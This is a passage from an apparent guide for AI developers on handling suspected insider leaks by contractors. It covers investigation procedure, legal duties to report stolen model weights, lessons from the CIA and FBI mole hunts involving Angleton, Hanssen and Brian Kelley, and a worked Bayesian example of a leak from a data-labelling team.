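A developer can lock its own laptop and read its own logs without permission, but for everything else it depends on its contract with the supplier. The contract should require the supplier to preserve logs on request, hand them over within a day or so, let an investigator copy any device used for the developer's work, and let the developer speak directly to the supplier's workers. Without these terms, the developer may have to wait for the supplier's cooperation or a court order while the logs expire.

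The supplier normally has to handle discipline and pay because it is the suspect's employer. It should not investigate alone, however, because it wants to keep the developer as a customer and one of its managers may have placed the suspect. A joint investigation under an outside lawyer is usually better, with the developer examining its own systems and an independent specialist examining the supplier's.

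The supplier may also be under hostile control, so the developer should collect everything it can from its own systems before telling the supplier about the suspicion. Several suspicious workers who share a recruiter, administrator or bank account are a stronger sign of a controlled firm than one suspicious worker. In that case the developer should suspend the whole firm's access. It should also contact the workers through its own channels, since most of them may be honest and may know something useful.

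### Work out what was exposed and warn others

A damage assessment should start with everything the person or firm could access, because the logs may not show all that they took. If sabotage is possible, the developer should set aside the person's training examples and test any model trained on them. The developer may have to return to a version of the model saved before the person's first day.

Acting on a suspicion requires good access records. In 1986 the FBI learned that Moscow had arrested its two most important Soviet sources, Valery Martynov and Sergei Motorin. The Office of the Inspector General found that the bureau's task force could not establish who at the FBI had known about them, because document controls were poor. The task force therefore did not investigate any employees, yet it reported that it had found no evidence of a spy in the bureau.

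Aldrich Ames betrayed both men in June 1985, and Hanssen did so that October. A developer that catches one agent should therefore list the losses that the agent's spying cannot explain. Even a loss it can explain may have had a second cause. People who did not manage the suspect should lead the assessment. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General recommended that a body outside the FBI lead it for spies found within the bureau.

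The developer should warn the suspected outsider's other clients while they can still save their own logs. After the Mercor breach, for example, each customer had to work out what it had exposed. The warning can list dates, IP addresses, device identifiers and the kind of access involved without accusing anyone of spying. That gives the other companies something to search for and does less harm if the suspicion is wrong. Some of those companies may also be compromised, which is a reason to wait, so the developer should contact a named security officer at each one by telephone or in person.

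### Duties to report stolen weights

No American or European rule requires a developer to report every theft of model weights.

| Rule | Models covered | When theft of weights counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | If it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
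| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | If it leads to a "serious incident", such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice, for companies that have signed it | As in the AI Act | As a serious cybersecurity breach, even before anyone is hurt | Five days for the first report |

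California's rule on stolen weights requires a report only if someone is injured, and a hostile intelligence service may quietly run a stolen model for years without injuring anyone. A company that had signed the European code would still have to report the theft within five days. These rules are new and legislators are still amending them, so lawyers should check the current text. None of them is aimed at the theft of algorithmic insights. Other laws may apply if the thief also took personal data, and customers' contracts may set shorter deadlines. The security team should record exactly when it discovered the theft, since the deadlines depend on that time.

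### The CIA's hunt for moles

James Angleton, who ran counterintelligence at the CIA from 1954 to 1974, had good reasons to fear that Soviet intelligence had penetrated the agency. *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (Royden, 2011) describes how Operation Trust and the false WiN command shaped his view of Soviet methods. Kim Philby had also been a close contact, and 22 of his 113 recorded visits to the CIA included a meeting with Angleton.

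In December 1961 the Soviet intelligence officer Anatoliy Golitsyn defected and said that Moscow had an agent in the CIA. He knew the agent as "Sasha" and thought his real name began with K and ended in "ski". Angleton came to believe that there were several such agents and that nearly every other Soviet defector was a fake. He let Golitsyn read CIA personnel files to look for suspects. A clue like a first letter fits many people. If 4% of surnames began with K, it would fit 200 people in an organisation of 5,000.

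The CIA's *JFK Case* (2019), a set of extracts from the agency's history of its counterintelligence staff, shows that Angleton's staff secretly investigated more than 40 serving officers. After Angleton left, a lawyer on the staff spent over a year reading the files and found nothing of merit in any of them. Sasha did exist, but the main suspects were staff officers and he was a contract agent, Igor Orlov, who had worked for the CIA in Germany and had once used the name Kopatzky.

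Accounts differ on how much harm the hunt did. Deseret News' *20-Year Search for CIA Moles Was Shattering*, a report on a book by the journalist David Wise, says the hunt damaged or destroyed more than 120 careers and that the CIA later secretly compensated officers who had suffered. Royden cites veterans who said Angleton's theories paralysed operations against the Soviet Union. Robarge (2009), in *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors*, thinks that claim is not fully proven and that Wise exaggerated when he wrote that the search "shattered" the agency. But he agrees that the hunt did more damage than Sasha had.

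Robarge also argues that Angleton was justified in suspecting a penetration, given the Soviet record. Angleton's mistake was to rely on one defector whose claims he could not independently check. The CIA had made a similar mistake with WiN, though in that case it trusted an assurance rather than an accusation.

### The wrong man at the CIA

The CIA officer whose name Hanssen found was Brian Kelley. He had broken the case of Felix Bloch, an American diplomat suspected of spying for Moscow, but someone warned the Russians before the FBI could catch Bloch in the act. According to CBS News' *To Catch A Spy*, Kelley said that only about seven people at the CIA had known about the case, and that investigators had eliminated everybody but him. The warning had come from Hanssen, who worked at the FBI.

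Investigators searched Kelley's house, tapped his phones and gave him a polygraph test, which he passed. They then sent a man posing as a Russian officer to his door to offer him an escape. Kelley reported the visit the next morning. His lawyer told CBS News that the investigators treated both the passed test and the report as signs of a brilliant spy. They also found a hand-drawn map of his jogging routes in a park and mistook it for a plan of places to leave secret documents.

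A test is useful only if its result can lower suspicion as well as raise it. With the strict threshold in the earlier polygraph example, 20% of spies and 84% of innocent people pass, so a pass should cut the odds of guilt to about a quarter of what they were. If investigators would treat either a pass or a failure as evidence of guilt, they have no reason to run the test.

In August 1999 investigators accused Kelley to his face of being a Russian agent. They also told his family and colleagues that he was one, and the CIA suspended him with pay for about a year and a half. About eight of the roughly 25 investigators believed he was telling the truth, and several senior FBI managers had serious doubts, but the FBI still sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that presented his guilt as certain. Kelley was cleared only because the FBI bought a Russian file that contained a tape of the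 spy's voice, and someone recognised it as Hanssen's.

The Office of the Inspector General considered the initial choice of Kelley as a suspect understandable but criticised what followed, especially the FBI's failure to open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees. Hanssen resumed spying in 1999, while the FBI was pursuing Kelley. A false suspicion can therefore harm security as well as the suspect, because it stops people from looking for the real agent.

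### Safeguards for the suspect and the investigation

Both cases needed a reviewer who had no stake in the theory. In 1959 an internal survey recommended moving investigations of CIA employees from Angleton's staff to the Office of Security, but the agency did not do so. A developer can ask a lawyer or security specialist from outside the project to review the case. The reviewer needs the original evidence because a report can leave out its weaknesses, as the FBI's report on Kelley did.

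Investigators should also look for evidence against their theory. Before each test, they can write down which result would make them less suspicious. One person should make the best case for other explanations, including a leak from the investigators' own department. In February 1999 Thomas Kimmel, a senior FBI agent, urged the bureau to look for a spy among its own staff. He told CBS News that the bureau had replied it was 99.9% sure there was none.

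A suspension needs a time limit, such as 14 days, after which the reviewer must approve any extension. Proof sometimes takes years, so a limit could return a real agent to their previous work. The developer can avoid this by offering the person less sensitive work at the same pay while a small team keeps the investigation open.

A leak inquiry may also lead to a whistleblower rather than a spy. Investigators should ask where the material went before asking who was disloyal, and should not search the channel through which people report safety concerns. Legal protection for outsiders is uneven. SB 53 protects certain employees of AI developers but not contractors, while the EU's whistleblower directive also covers people who work for contractors and suppliers. American trade-secret law protects anyone who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a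 suspected crime.

When a developer clears someone, it should give them their lost pay and a written statement, and correct the accusation with everyone who heard it. This is especially important for contractors, because an agency may quietly stop offering work to someone a client once suspected.

### A leak from a team of 12

Suppose that 12 contractors from one agency prepare training data, and each has a copy of a memo on how the developer selects examples. Each copy has a different set of ten identifying marks. On Monday morning, a friendly researcher finds the memo on a public website. Someone has edited it, but seven of the ten marks remain, and they match only the copy that went to a contractor called Maria.

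In the first hour, the security lead saves the web page, stops the deletion of logs and tells a lawyer and one senior manager. Watching the team before acting would reveal little, since whoever published the memo must expect an investigation. The team can also alter training data, so the developer suspends all 12 accounts and locks the laptops, telling everyone that this is a security check and that they will be paid during it. The developer also sets aside the data the team has delivered since receiving the memo.

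By evening a second analyst, who does not know the first result, has also matched the copy to Maria. The lawyer finds that no weights or personal data are missing, so no reporting deadline applies. The developer informs the FBI anyway, because a hostile intelligence service may be involved.

On Tuesday the logs show that Maria's laptop opened the memo twice, once during her shift and once at 2:40 on Saturday morning. The second time, someone was controlling the laptop through the agency's remote support tool. Suppose investigators had thought it equally likely that Maria leaked the memo or that somebody else used her account. If they would expect to see such a session in 5% of cases where she was guilty and 60% of cases where she was not, the odds become

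1 × (0.05 / 0.60) = 1 to 12

The probability that Maria leaked the memo falls from 50% to about 8%. The support tool could reach every laptop on the team, so the damage assessment now has to cover anything that any of the 12 people could open.

The developer copies the laptops before it explains anything to the agency, then uses its contract to demand the support tool's logs. The logs show that someone used an administrator's login from an unfamiliar address and connected to computers at two other clients. The developer gives both clients the times and the address. On Wednesday it interviews Maria with a person of her choice present, and what she says matches the logs.

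On the tenth day, an independent reviewer asks whether the intruder's route is closed, whether any evidence still points to a member of the team, and whether the training data are clean. The developer has removed the support tool, issued new logins and tested the data, so all 12 contractors can return. Maria and the agency receive a letter clearing her. The administrator stays locked out until investigators find out how someone else got the login.

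The decision would be harder if the agency's logs had expired. An 8% suspicion is 80 times the 0.1% rate used in earlier examples. That is too high to give Maria access to sensitive training data, but it doesn't justify dismissing her. She could do less sensitive work at the same pay, with a review after 30 days. If the agency had the logs but refused to hand them over, the developer should not restore access for any of the 12 through that agency, because it could not tell whether the intruder still controlled the agency's systems.
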